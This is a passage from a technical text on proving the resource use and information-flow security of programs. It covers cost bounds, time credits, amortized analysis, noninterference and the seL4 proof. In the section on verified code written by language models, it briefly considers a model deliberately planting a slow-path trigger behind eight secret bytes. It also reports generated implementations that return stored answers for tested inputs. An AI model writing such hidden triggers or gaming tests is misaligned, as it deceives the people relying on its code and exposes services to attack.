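It returns the right answer, leaves both arrays unchanged and sends nothing anywhere. It terminates because the arrays get shorter with each call. With 16-byte tokens nobody would notice a problem. But suppose the service starts to accept tokens of any length n. The first call copies n − 1 bytes from each array, the second copies n − 2, and so on, so the total number of bytes copied is

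2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 + 0 = n(n − 1)

This is 240 for a 16-byte token and about 100 million for a 10,000-byte one, whereas the ordinary loop copies nothing. Up to n + 1 calls are also active at once, and each takes up space on the stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of active calls.

### Cost models and cost bounds

A cost model is a rule that assigns a number of steps or units of memory to each operation. A cost bound is a function of the input that the program's cost never exceeds. For the ordinary Check, a simple model charges one step for each test, assignment and return. The contract then gains a clause:

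```
Check(secret, guess) returns result
  requires  length(secret) = n and length(guess) = n
  ensures   result = true if and only if
            secret[k] = guess[k] for every k below n
  cost      at most 3·n + 3 steps
```

The proof adds a counter to the loop invariant. Setting i to 0 takes one step and each complete pass takes three (two tests and an assignment), so the count at the top of the loop is always 3i + 1. If the loop runs to its end, i equals n. One last test and the return then bring the total to 3n + 3. If the function returns early at position i, the total is 3i + 4, which is at most 3n + 1.

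The copying version can't meet any clause of the form "at most c·n steps". If copying each byte takes one step, copying alone takes n(n − 1) steps, which exceeds c·n whenever n > c + 1.

People often leave the constant open and write O(n), meaning "at most some constant times n, for large n". This is convenient but weak. If the contract fixes the token length at 16 bytes, every version that terminates runs in constant time, or O(1), even one that first counts down from 2¹²⁸. A separate problem is that an upper limit still allows the running time to vary with the secret.

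*Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (Mannucci and Thuro, 2025) distinguishes three numbers: the budget r that somebody allows, the bound b that a tool derives from the code, and the amount k of the resource that a run actually uses. The aim is k ≤ b ≤ r. The paper's rules derive b from the parts of a program, adding the bounds of parts that run in sequence and taking the larger bound of two branches.

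Their theorem covers only programs without recursion, and even there the published rules seem to undercount. When a program passes a function as an argument, the rules count the steps in its body once, however often the receiver calls it. Suppose each function call and each conditional counts as one step, and a program passes a function containing one conditional to code that calls it twice. The rules give a bound of 4 steps, for three calls and one conditional, but the run takes 5 because the conditional is evaluated twice.

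### Counting steps inside the program

The most direct method is to have the program count its own steps. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer science library for Lean whose `TimeM` type pairs a value with a number. Running two computations in sequence adds their numbers, and the command `tick` adds one.

One example is merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. The code counts each comparison. One theorem establishes that the result is a sorted version of the input. Another establishes that sorting n elements takes at most n·⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, or 10,000 for a list of 1,000.

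Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness: the programmer places the ticks by hand and can get them wrong. Their merge sort also measures and splits the list without any ticks. This is harmless because the theorem is stated only for comparisons, and the other work grows at the same rate. The same choice would be misleading for the copying version of Check. If it ticks once per comparison, `TimeM` gives a count of exactly n, which omits the quadratic copying. Somebody therefore has to check the ticks as carefully as the contract, especially if the author of the code placed them.

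### Time credits

Separation logic offers a way to charge for steps without a counter in the program. The assertion $k means that the program owns k time credits, and every step uses one up. Credits behave like memory cells in that the program can divide them but not duplicate them:

$(j + k) = $j \* $k

With S and G for the contents of the arrays, as before, the contract of the ordinary Check becomes:

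{secret ↦ S \* guess ↦ G \* $(3n + 3)} Check {secret ↦ S \* guess ↦ G, and result = true if and only if S = G}

A program that starts with 3n + 3 credits and can't make more has to stop within 3n + 3 steps, so the triple also implies termination. Function calls use the frame rule. The caller passes the credits and memory that the call needs and keeps the rest. *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* (2018) automates this bookkeeping in Isabelle, another proof assistant. At each command, its tool looks first for the memory the command needs, then for enough credits, and carries the remainder forward.

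Credits are more useful when a program can save them for later. *Amortised Resource Analysis with Separation Logic* (Atkey, 2011) attaches them to data structures, for example one credit to each element of a linked list. A later operation that walks through the list can spend those credits.

The method's best-known success is with union-find, a data structure that records which elements belong to the same group. Each group is a tree, and its root represents the group. The operation `find` climbs from an element to its root, and `union` merges two groups by attaching the smaller tree to the root of the larger. `find` also makes every element it passes a direct child of the root. This slows the current call but speeds up later ones, so the running time is hard to analyze one call at a time.

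According to *Simplified and Verified* (2025), hanging small trees under large ones limits both operations to O(log n) steps for n elements. With the reattaching as well, up to n − 1 unions and m finds together take

O(n + m·α(m + n, n))

steps. Here α is the inverse of the Ackermann function, and since that function grows absurdly fast, α stays below 5 for any input a computer could hold. Arthur Charguéraud and François Pottier proved a bound of this kind for an actual implementation. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, lists their proof among the machine-checked results on resource use. The credits that earlier operations left in the trees pay for the reattaching.

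A single count of steps isn't enough for parallel programs. *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026) uses separate credits for work (the total number of steps on all processors) and span (the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another).

### The potential method

Saving credits is a form of amortized analysis, which bounds the total cost of a series of operations instead of the cost of each one. Suppose the login service keeps waiting requests in a queue made of two stacks, `back` and `front`. It adds a new request by pushing it onto `back`, and removes the oldest by popping it from `front`. If `front` is empty, it first moves everything from `back` to `front`, which reverses the order and puts the oldest request on top.

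If we count each push or pop as one step, adding a request takes one step. Removing a request usually takes one step too, but it takes 2b + 1 steps if `front` is empty and `back` holds b requests. A naive worst-case bound for n operations is therefore quadratic in n.

This is far too pessimistic, because each request moves from `back` to `front` only once. The potential method turns that observation into a proof. It assigns each state of the data structure a number called its potential, here twice the length of `back`, and defines the amortized cost of an operation as its actual cost plus the change in potential.

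| Operation | Actual steps | Potential afterwards | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Add b | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Add c | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Remove a | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The slow removal takes six steps to move three requests and a seventh to pop one. The potential falls by 6, so the amortized time is 1 step. Adding a request always takes 3 amortized steps, and removing one takes at most 1. The potential starts at 0 and never becomes negative, so the actual total can't exceed the amortized total, and n operations starting from an empty queue take at most 3n steps.

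Somebody had to think of "twice the length of `back`". Automatic amortized resource analysis, which Chu and colleagues trace to work by Hofmann and Jost on the heap use of functional programs, finds such numbers by itself. It gives each list a type that specifies a potential per element. For the queue, let p be the potential of each request in `back`, q that of each request in `front`, and let the caller pay e steps for adding and d for removing. The code then imposes three conditions:

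```
e ≥ 1 + p        adding: one push, plus the new request's potential
p ≥ 2 + q        moving a request: one pop and one push
d + q ≥ 1        removing: one pop
```

These conditions are linear, so a standard optimization solver can solve them. One solution is p = 2, q = 0, e = 3 and d = 1, the same as in the table. Another is p = 3, q = 1, e = 4 and d = 0, which assigns everything to the addition. The best solution depends on how the rest of the program uses the queue, and the solver finds it for the whole program. The typing is also a certificate that a simple checker can confirm.

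No such analysis can find a bound for every program that has one, because the problem is undecidable in general. But the range of programs that can be analyzed keeps growing. Chu and colleagues extended the method to exceptions and effect handlers, which are hard to analyze because control can jump to a distant part of the program that then does work of its own. They tested 20 programs, 14 of which earlier methods could not analyze.

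The queue's bound tacitly requires the program to use each state of the queue only once. In a pure language such as Lean, the queue is a value, and a program can keep an old one. If `front` is empty and `back` holds b requests, every removal from that old queue takes 2b + 1 steps, but the stored potential covers only one such removal. Separation logic enforces the condition because a program can't duplicate credits.

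### A bound for every operation

An amortized bound does not limit any single operation. With a million requests in `back`, one removal can take 2,000,001 steps, and whoever made that request has to wait.

*Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified* (Firsov, 2026) proves the stronger kind of bound for a problem where it is unusually hard to get. The task is to maintain a sequence, insert new elements after existing ones, and answer which of two elements comes first. The usual solution gives each element a numerical label and compares labels. A new element gets the average of its neighbors' labels. If two neighbors are labeled 8 and 16, repeated insertions right after 8 get the labels 12, 10 and 9. No whole number is then left between 8 and 9, so the program has to relabel some elements before it can insert another there.

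Doing all the relabeling at once makes that insertion slow. Researchers have known since 1987 how to spread the work so that every operation takes constant time, but as far as Firsov knows, nobody had implemented such an algorithm before. His version does a fixed amount of this work at each insertion, moving a few elements at a time into new groups. He proved in Lean that every operation takes at most a fixed number of steps, regardless of the sequence's length.

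He wrote the program in a small language whose interpreter counts every instruction, so nobody can misplace a tick. But the interpreter counts arithmetic on numbers of any size as one step, which would make the problem trivial. A program could use fractions as labels and never run out, but the labels could be n bits long after n insertions, so there would be no limit on the work done in a single counted step.

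Firsov therefore proved a second bound, on the size of the numbers. Counting operations from 0, operation i computes no value longer than

128·⌊log₂(i + 1)⌋ + 1286 bits

For the millionth operation this is 3,718 bits, or 59 words on a 64-bit processor. The constant-time theorem holds for a machine with words that wide, but no such machine exists. In practice the algorithm does better than the bound suggests. An unverified version in ordinary code inserts within a small factor of the speed of an AVL tree, a standard balanced search tree.

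The proof took about 78,000 lines of Lean. An earlier proof on paper had already revealed a design bug that extensive testing had missed. The bug affected only resource use, and testing may well miss such bugs in general because the answers are still right.

### Stack and heap

Running time only accumulates, but a program gets stack space back when a function returns, so a memory bound applies to peak use. If a function calls f and then g, the two calls take the sum of their times but need only the larger of their stack spaces.

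Stack bounds also depend on the compiler. In *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), Xavier Leroy explains that CompCert, his verified C compiler, may move variables from processor registers to the stack. A program that fits into N bytes before compilation can therefore run out of stack afterwards. Leroy avoided this problem by assuming unlimited memory in CompCert's correctness theorem, but acknowledged that the assumption weakened the theorem considerably.

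*Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (2022) describes how Quentin Carbonneaux and co-authors extended CompCert in 2014. With their extension, a programmer can prove a stack bound for the C code and get one that holds for the compiled x86 program. They used a quantitative Hoare logic, in which an assertion gives each state a number, the stack space still needed, instead of "true" or "false".

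For the copying Check, the bound for C would be (n + 1)·F, where F is the space one call takes. F is unknown until the compiler has laid out the function. If F is 48 bytes, a call with 16-byte tokens needs 17 × 48 = 816 bytes.

Heap memory is harder to account for, at least in languages with a garbage collector, a part of the runtime that frees memory the program can no longer reach. A proof about a C program can subtract memory at the line that frees it, but a garbage-collected program has no such line.

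The copying Check allocates n(n − 1) bytes in total. Once a call has made its two copies, it no longer needs the arrays it received. If the collector frees them immediately, the copies never occupy more than about 4n bytes. For a 10,000-byte token, the peak is about 40 kilobytes if the collector always frees arrays immediately and 100 megabytes if it never runs. Real collectors fall between these extremes, so the proof needs an assumption about when they run. It must also show that no other part of the program still refers to the old arrays. Even then, the compiler might leave an unused reference on the stack, which would keep the collector from freeing the array.

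One approach is to forbid programs whose memory use is hard to bound. Barthe mentions a verified algorithm that checks that a program in JavaCard, the version of Java for smart cards, allocates no memory inside loops. A program that passes runs in bounded memory whatever the garbage collector does, but the algorithm also rejects many harmless programs.

### From steps to seconds

None of these bounds is in seconds. A car's braking controller must respond within milliseconds, and a proven bound of 3n + 3 steps can guarantee that only if we know how long a step can take.

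On a modern processor, the time needed to read a byte depends heavily on whether it is in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a read takes 4 cycles if the byte is in the cache and 200 if it isn't. Check reads up to 32 bytes, so if the analysis has to assume that every read misses the cache, the reads take at most 32 × 200 = 6,400 cycles. But the processor loads memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. If each array lies within one block, only the first read of each can miss, and the total is at most 2 × 200 + 30 × 4 = 520 cycles.

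The processor also has a pipeline, so it starts an instruction before the previous ones have finished. It predicts which way a branch will go, and if the prediction is wrong, it discards the work done since. On some processors, a cache hit can make the whole program slower than a miss would, because it changes the order of later instructions. Assuming the slowest outcome at each step therefore doesn't always give the longest total time.

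Worst-case execution time analysis tries to produce a safe upper bound on a program's running time, measured in cycles. According to *CROSSCHECK I* (Dall'Olio, 2026), industrial tools combine a bound on each loop's iterations, a model of the processor's timing, and a search for the slowest path through the program. The simplest path rule adds the times of consecutive statements, uses the time of the slower branch of each conditional, and multiplies the time of each loop body by the loop's bound.

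Dall'Olio's own system covers the loops and the paths. A separate tool, which need not be trusted, writes a certificate containing the program with its invariants and potentials. A checker verified in Lean then checks the certificate using integer arithmetic. The result bounds the total weight of the instructions in every execution, but each instruction's weight is fixed. To get a safe number of cycles for Check, one would have to give every read a weight of 200 and accept the 6,400 cycles.

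The operating-system kernel seL4 mostly runs with interrupts switched off, so a device that needs attention may have to wait until the kernel finishes its current task. The proof of functional correctness guarantees that each system call produces the right result, but it doesn't limit that wait. Researchers published a timing analysis of the compiled kernel for an ARM processor in 2011, and the developers added points within long operations, such as deleting large objects, where the kernel checks for waiting interrupts. Later work used facts from the correctness proof to bound loops and rule out impossible paths in the timing analysis. The analysis also requires the worst-case timing of every instruction, which manufacturers of recent processors often don't publish.

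### The speed of verified programs written by models

If a contract has no clause on resource use, whoever writes the code decides how fast it runs. In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) let language models make that decision and measured the result.

In Djinnlang, a programmer writes only specifications. A translator turns them into Dafny proof obligations, and a model writes the code and the proofs. One obligation is that an allowed output always exists, and another is that any two outputs allowed for the same input are equal. Check's contract would meet both. Because these obligations fix what a function returns, the model can choose only how to compute it.

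For the experiment, a language model wrote specifications for a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language, and the researchers checked them. The compressor's specification requires the shortest possible encoding, which fixes even the compression ratio. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each produced verified versions of all three programs and then had one round to make them faster. Both proved all 256 obligations. Astra took 33 minutes and used about $47 of usage, while Fable took 21 hours and used $1,026.

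The optimized programs took very different times on identical inputs:

| Task | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.13 s | 47.84 s | 368 |
| Compressing 2 MB of DNA data | 0.24 s | 28.55 s | 119 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.63 s | 25.63 s | 41 |
| A billion interpreter steps | 18.5 s | 189.3 s | 10 |

Henniger and colleagues summarize the cheaply produced programs as "three to four hundred times slower". Among the optimized programs, this is true only for the hard Sudoku puzzles; on the other tasks, the ratio ranged from about 9 to 119. Before optimization, the gap was sometimes smaller (about three times on the billion interpreter steps) and sometimes much larger. Astra's first Sudoku solver was at least 1,380 times slower than Fable's, since it had not finished after 900 seconds on puzzles that Fable's solved in 0.65 seconds.

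Astra's first compressor crashed with a stack overflow after about a tenth of a second on all three test files. Dafny had accepted proofs that the function terminates and returns the right output, which it would do on a machine with unlimited stack.

Two programs with provably identical outputs differed in speed by a factor of several hundred, which shows how little the contract constrained them. The comparison doesn't show that one model is worse at writing fast code, because Fable spent far more time and effort on speed. Henniger and colleagues say it is unclear whether Astra would have caught up given the same time.

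In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to control resource use without proving anything about it. They had models write Lean specifications and implementations for 3,037 programming problems from the website LeetCode. The tests used small inputs, on which even an inefficient program can be fast. One problem is to count the subsequences of a certain form in a list. Trying every subset is fast enough for the test lists, which have four to six elements, but not for the lists of 100,000 elements that the problem allows.

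A language model therefore reviewed each implementation that had passed its tests, and rejected 717 of 3,667, or 19.6%. It gave these reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| Recursion on a fuel counter, which might run out on larger inputs | 270 |
| Too slow for the largest permitted inputs | 234 |
| Repeats a calculation already in the specification | 198 |
| Returns stored answers for the tested inputs | 15 |

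Only the second group concerns cost directly, so about 6% of the implementations that passed every test were too slow in the reviewer's judgment.

The researchers proved correctness for a test set that included nine of the implementations with fuel counters. All nine had enough fuel, so the reviewer had been overcautious about them. The reviewer's 234 verdicts about speed have no such check, because a correctness proof doesn't measure how many steps a program takes. For 133 problems, the pipeline gave up after two retries and kept an implementation that the reviewer had rejected, in 27 cases because of its resource use.

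### When an attacker chooses the input

A program that is slow only on rare inputs is usually acceptable, unless someone can send it those inputs on purpose. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable for everyone else, and one way to carry it out is to find and send the requests that take the most time or memory.

Suppose the login service stores its tokens in a hash table, which computes a number from each token and uses it to pick one of many lists. If 100,000 tokens spread evenly across the lists, adding one means comparing it with only a few others. But if an attacker registers 100,000 tokens that all land in the same list, and each addition scans that list, the service makes about five billion comparisons. A theorem about the average running time would still be true, because it assumes random tokens. The service needs either a hash function with a secret random key, so that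 the attacker can't predict the lists, or a data structure that stays fast in the worst case, such as a balanced tree.

Amortized bounds hold even when an attacker chooses the sequence of operations, but the attacker can also choose when the slow operation happens. They can fill the two-stack queue without being noticed, then trigger the long removal when the service is busiest.

The bound must also depend on the right quantity. The ZIP parser that crashed in the lean-zip experiment requested as much memory as the file's size field specified. A clause limiting memory to a constant times the recorded size would have permitted the crash, because a few bytes are enough to record a huge size. A limit based on the file's actual length would have ruled it out. But that limit is too strict for decompression, because a small file can legitimately expand into a large one, so the caller has to supply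 a maximum output size.

Henniger and colleagues raise the possibility that a model deliberately writes code that is slow on certain inputs. For example, a version of Check could count to 2⁴⁰ whenever the guess begins with eight particular bytes, which would take about 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. It would still meet its contract, and random guesses would trigger the delay on average once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. Anyone who knew the eight bytes could tie up a thread with every request.

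They plan to let programmers specify performance in Djinnlang. They suggest enforcing these specifications with either verified resource analysis or automatically generated benchmarks, and consider benchmarks more practical. Benchmarks would have exposed Astra's slow Sudoku solver immediately, but would almost certainly miss the eight bytes. An attempt to prove the bound 3n + 3 would fail at the counting loop.

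## Can what an observer sees depend on a secret?

Suppose the login service wants Check to return a one-byte diagnostic code along with its answer. Nobody has decided yet what the codes will mean, so the contract gains only the clause 0 ≤ code ≤ 255. This version meets it:

```
code := secret[guess[0] mod 16]
i := 0
while i < 16:
    if secret[i] ≠ guess[i]: return (false, code)
    i := i + 1
return (true, code)
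```

The first byte of the guess selects a byte of the secret, and the function returns that byte as the code. An attacker who submits sixteen guesses, whose first bytes run from 0 to 15, learns the whole secret. None of the clauses from the earlier sections would rule this function out, because it always finishes, changes neither array, makes no system calls and takes only one step more than the ordinary version.

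### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the property that does. It is called noninterference. Divide a program's inputs into public ones, L, and secret ones, H, and let out(L, H) be everything an observer sees. For a deterministic program that always finishes, noninterference means:

out(L, H₁) = out(L, H₂) for all L, H₁ and H₂

The formula means that two executions with the same public inputs must look the same, whatever the secrets are. In Check, the guess is public. If the guess starts with 0, a secret that starts with 7 produces the code 7 and one that starts with 9 produces the code 9, so this version violates the formula.

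Someone has to decide what "out" includes. UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* argues that a proof of security is always relative to a threat model, which describes the adversary's abilities and what needs protecting. For example, an observer with a stopwatch can measure running time as well as see the returned values, but the formula covers running time only if "out" includes it.

### Trace properties and hyperproperties

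A trace property is a requirement that one can check on each execution separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. Formally, a trace property is a set P of allowed traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it if T ⊆ P.

Noninterference is not a trace property. To see why, take three programs that have one secret bit h as input and output one public bit:

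| Program | Output if h = 0 | Output if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 |

No set of allowed traces can capture noninterference. Suppose a set P did. Zero satisfies noninterference, so P must contain its trace "h is 0, output 0". One satisfies it too, so P must contain "h is 1, output 1". These are Copy's only two traces, so Copy would also satisfy noninterference, although it outputs the secret. A run-time monitor that judges each run by its own events therefore can't enforce noninterference exactly. It must either allow Copy or block one of the harmless programs.

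Clarkson and Schneider put the requirement on the whole set of traces. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces is one of those sets. Besides secrecy, hyperproperties can express requirements such as "the mean response time over all executions is at most one second". This is a hyperproperty because one slow execution is acceptable if enough others are fast.

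Some hyperproperties are easier to handle because a few traces are enough to show a violation. A hyperproperty is k-safety if at most k finite traces are enough to demonstrate any violation, whatever else the system does. The two-run formula for noninterference is 2-safety, and the runs with the codes 7 and 9 are enough to show that the leaking Check violates it. Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and can output one share at a time. The requirement that it never output all k, even across separate executions, is k-safety.

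### Why refinement can lose secrecy

One might hope that if a specification keeps a secret, every implementation that refines it does too. The argument against this has four steps.

1. Refinement may remove behaviors from a system but never adds any.
2. A trace property holds if every behavior lies in the allowed set P. Removing behaviors can't change that, so refinement preserves every trace property.
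3. If a specification leaves an output open, it keeps a secret as long as the set of possible outputs is the same for every value of the secret.
4. Removing behaviors can make those sets differ.

The smallest example is a specification that allows the output 0 or 1, whatever the secret bit h is. Writing each behavior as a pair (h, output), we have:

```
specification    (0,0)  (0,1)  (1,0)  (1,1)
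implementation   (0,0)                (1,1)
```

The specification allows both outputs for both secrets, so an observer learns nothing about the secret. The implementation, the program Copy, refines the specification because its behaviors are a subset of those allowed, but it leaks the secret completely. Check's diagnostic code has the same flaw, with 256 permitted values instead of two.

The first two steps follow from the definitions, and the fourth from the example, so any objection must be to the third. One can reply that the specification was never secure. It contains the behaviors (0,0) and (1,1), which have the same public inputs but different outputs, so it already violates the two-run formula. The version of noninterference that applies this formula to nondeterministic systems is called observational determinism, and refinement preserves it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement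 also preserves every hyperproperty whose violations can always be demonstrated by a finite set of finite traces. According to *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021), refinement preserves a hyperproperty if its definition begins only with "for all executions" and never requires that some other execution exist.

A drawback of observational determinism is that the specification can't leave open anything an observer might see, so somebody has to decide what the diagnostic code will be, even if it is always 0. Observational determinism also rejects a program that outputs a fair coin flip, even though the flip reveals nothing about any secret. Some visible nondeterminism is hard to avoid, for example when a scheduler decides which of several processes runs next.

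But step 3's looser definition has a worse problem. It accepts a program that outputs the secret bit h 99% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise, because both outputs are possible for both secrets. An observer who takes the output for the secret is right 99% of the time. The stricter definition seems better for a specification that somebody will later refine.

Another reply is to keep the loose specification and restrict refinement. An implementer might be allowed to remove a possible output only for every secret at once. Removing the output 1 for both values of h gives the program Zero, which reveals nothing about h. This rule excludes Copy, which removes a different output for each value of h. Clarkson and Schneider mention earlier work on refinement methods that are valid for particular security policies. Each refinement step then has an extra proof obligation that again compares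 executions.

Check's original contract fully determines the result, so every implementation reveals the same information through it. The contract doesn't limit what the rest of the trace can reveal. Barthe points out that the usual definition of a correct compiler is a form of refinement with the same weakness.

### Proofs about two runs

Noninterference compares two runs of a program, but a Hoare triple describes only one. In *Secure information flow by self-composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011) join two copies of the program into one, renaming every variable in the second copy, so that a single Hoare triple can describe both runs.

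For example, suppose the diagnostic code should repeat the first byte of the guess, and a programmer computes it in a roundabout way from t = secret[0] XOR guess[0]. The self-composed program is:

```
t     := secret[0] XOR guess[0]
code  := t XOR secret[0]
t'    := secret'[0] XOR guess'[0]
code' := t' XOR secret'[0]
```

The precondition is guess = guess', and the postcondition is code = code'. Nothing relates secret to secret', so the proof has to work for any two secrets.

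1. After the second line, code = secret[0] XOR guess[0] XOR secret[0]. XORing with the same byte twice cancels out, so code = guess[0].
2. The last two lines change neither code nor guess. By the same calculation, they leave code' = guess'[0].
3. The two guesses are equal, so code = code'.

If we try this with the leaking version of Check, the first copy ends with code = secret[k] and the second with code' = secret'[k], where k is the same public position. To finish the proof, we would need the secrets to agree at k, but the precondition doesn't guarantee this.

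Clarkson and Schneider proved that the method works for every k-safety hyperproperty. Checking such a property on a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies that run side by side. Lamport and Schneider also covered definitions that require another execution to exist, including the looser definition of secrecy. Their method uses tools for TLA+, a language for describing and checking designs for concurrent systems, and the user has to supply a rule for constructing the required execution.

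Running the copies one after the other gets awkward when there are loops. Suppose the code is the sum of the bytes of the guess, modulo 256. The first loop is over before the second begins, so the proof needs an invariant that describes exactly what the first loop computed, and the same invariant again for the second. A **relational program logic** avoids this by reasoning about both runs in step. Its assertions relate two states, and for this loop the invariant is just

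guess = guess', i = i' and code = code'

Each pass adds the same byte to both sums, so the invariant holds whatever the loop computes. The proof is harder when a secret sends the two runs down different branches, because they no longer execute the same steps.

**Security types** take much less work than either method. The programmer labels each variable as public or secret, and a type checker applies a few rules. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues give a compact set of rules for a small language in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*. An expression that contains a secret variable is secret, and the program may not output it or assign it to a public variable. Inside a branch or loop whose condition is secret, the program may not output anything or assign to any public variable. Without this second rule, the program could leak one bit of a secret by setting a public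 variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other.

These checks are fast and need no invariants, but they reject some harmless programs. They would reject the XOR example, because t is secret and the next line assigns an expression containing t to the public variable code. *Secure information flow by self composition* gives a shorter example, a program that sets its output to the secret and immediately overwrites it with 0. Self-composition can prove both programs secure.

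### Check has to reveal something

The ordinary version of Check, with no diagnostic code, also violates noninterference. For the same guess, it returns true if the secret equals the guess and false if the secret is different, as its contract requires. To satisfy noninterference, Check would have to give the same answer for every secret, which would make it useless for logging in.

A wrong guess reveals very little, because it rules out only one of 2¹²⁸ possible tokens. CMU's *Relaxing Noninterference* notes that people have used password checkers for decades without serious trouble from this leak. Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release* mentions that programs that sell information or do spreadsheet calculations also have to release some secret information.

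The deliberate release of secret information is called declassification. One way to allow it is to name an expression e whose value the program may reveal, and then to compare only those runs in which e has the same value:

if e(L, H₁) = e(L, H₂), then out(L, H₁) = out(L, H₂)

For Check, e is whether the secret equals the guess. The ordinary version satisfies this condition because its output is exactly e. The version with the leaking code still fails. If the guess starts with 0, a secret starting with 7 and one starting with 9 both make e false, but they produce different codes.

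It is much less clear what a declassification policy should control in general. The policy for Check limits *what* the program may reveal. Others limit *where* in the code a release may happen, *when* it may happen, or *who* may authorize it. These can give opposite verdicts on the same program. Suppose a service protects accounts with four-digit PINs, and its policy is that secret information may leave only through the return value of Check. A programmer then writes:

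```
for g = 0000 to 9999:
    if Check(pin, g): output g
```

This program outputs the PIN, and it obeys the policy because everything it reveals about the PIN came through Check. The program violates a policy that permits revealing only whether the PIN equals the number the user typed. Under that policy, any two PINs that differ from the user's number must produce the same output, but this program outputs the PIN itself.

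Even under the stricter policy, a user can try all 10,000 PINs without breaking a rule, because the policy applies to each call separately. The service also needs a limit on failed attempts. That limit is an ordinary trace property, and no condition on a single call to Check can replace it.

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands say the main concern is whether an attacker can misuse the release mechanism to extract more information than its designers intended. They found that the existing approaches had "somewhat unconnected semantic goals". The problem is partly technical, but it also requires a judgment about how much release is acceptable. A leak that is harmless for a random 16-byte token can compromise a PIN, even though the formula is the same for both.

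### Programs that leak by not finishing

The two-run formula covers only programs that always finish. Two definitions extend it to programs that may not. *Termination-insensitive* noninterference applies only to pairs of runs that both end. *Termination-sensitive* noninterference also requires that two runs with the same public inputs either both end or both run forever.

An earlier version of Check returned true for a correct guess and looped forever for a wrong one. For a fixed guess, it finishes only when the secret equals that guess, so there are no two finishing runs with different secrets to compare. The looping version therefore satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference, which the ordinary version violates. But anyone who waits long enough and gets no reply can conclude that the guess was wrong, so both versions reveal the same information.

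Researchers often defended the weaker definition by arguing that a program can leak at most one bit this way, which is whether it finished. Askarov and colleagues showed that this is false for programs that produce output as they run. Their example program outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. After each number, it checks whether that number was the secret and loops forever if it was, so the last number to appear is the secret. Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, three tools for checking information flow, accept programs of this kind because the branch that depends on the secret contains no outputs or assignments and so breaks none of their rules.

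For programs with output, the paper adapts the definition. Two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same outputs, except that one of them may stop producing output partway through. Askarov and colleagues prove that a leaking program can then do little better than count up to its secret. No program that satisfies the definition can reliably reveal its secret in a single run in time polynomial in the secret's length. This is reassuring for a random 16-byte token, which might take 2¹²⁸ outputs to reveal, but not for a four-digit PIN, which takes at most 10,000.

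The restriction to a single run is also important. Here is a variant in which the attacker chooses a position k:

```
for v = 0 to 255:
    output v
    if v = secret[k]: loop forever
```

For a given k, the outputs always follow the same sequence and differ only in where they stop, so the program satisfies the definition. Each run reveals one byte, so an attacker who can start the program sixteen times learns the entire token from at most 4,096 outputs.

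Enforcing the termination-sensitive definition takes more work. A type system can forbid every loop whose condition depends on a secret, but this rules out a lot of ordinary code. Another option is to prove that the program always finishes, in which case the two definitions agree. A proof of total correctness includes a proof of termination, so it can strengthen a guarantee about secrets even though its postcondition doesn't refer to them. Crashes can still leak the same information. If the program runs out of memory at the point where the example loops, an observer sees the output stop there too.

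### The seL4 proof

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof about information flow in the seL4 kernel. They describe it as the first complete proof of this kind for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel (a kernel that provides only the most basic services). The proof covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code.

The theorem concerns partitions, each of which is a group of threads with its own memory. A policy determines which partitions may send information to which others. If the system runs twice, from two states that can differ only in partitions the policy doesn't allow to influence a partition p, the theorem guarantees that the contents of p are the same in both runs after any number of steps. The policy can also require information to pass through an intermediate partition. For example, it might allow information to flow from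 a secret archive to a filter and from the filter to the network, but not directly from the archive to the network.

Murray and colleagues used an unwinding condition, which reduces the theorem from a claim about whole executions to a claim that if two states look the same to p before a single step, they look the same to p afterwards. They proved the theorem for an abstract specification, then carried it over to the C code using an earlier proof that the code refines that specification.

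The argument about refinement earlier in this section shows why that could have failed. The team chose a definition that refinement preserves, so the specification couldn't leave open anything that user programs might see. At first it did, because in several places the kernel made visible choices based on data that the specification didn't describe. Each one showed up in the proof as a possible leak. Removing these choices from the specification took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. Even so, this approach took far less work than a proof directly on the C code, which the team estimated would have taken more than 25 person-years.

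The proof also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. A program in seL4 can use an object, such as a region of memory, only if it holds a capability, a reference that it cannot forge. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own capability might be able to tell whether another partition still held one. The team closed this channel with a configuration rule. At startup, the system copies every capability that crosses a partition boundary and puts the copy where no partition can delete it.

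The theorem holds only for systems that follow such rules:

- The initial setup must match the policy.
- All interrupts except the timer must be off, so device drivers have to keep asking their devices whether anything has happened.
- Devices must not access memory directly.
- The system must run on a single processor.

The proof also assumes that the compiler, linker, hardware, startup code and 450 lines of assembly are correct. The definition is termination-insensitive, which is normally a weakness but not here, because the functional correctness proof had already shown that every kernel step finishes, and the timer guarantees that control returns to the scheduler.

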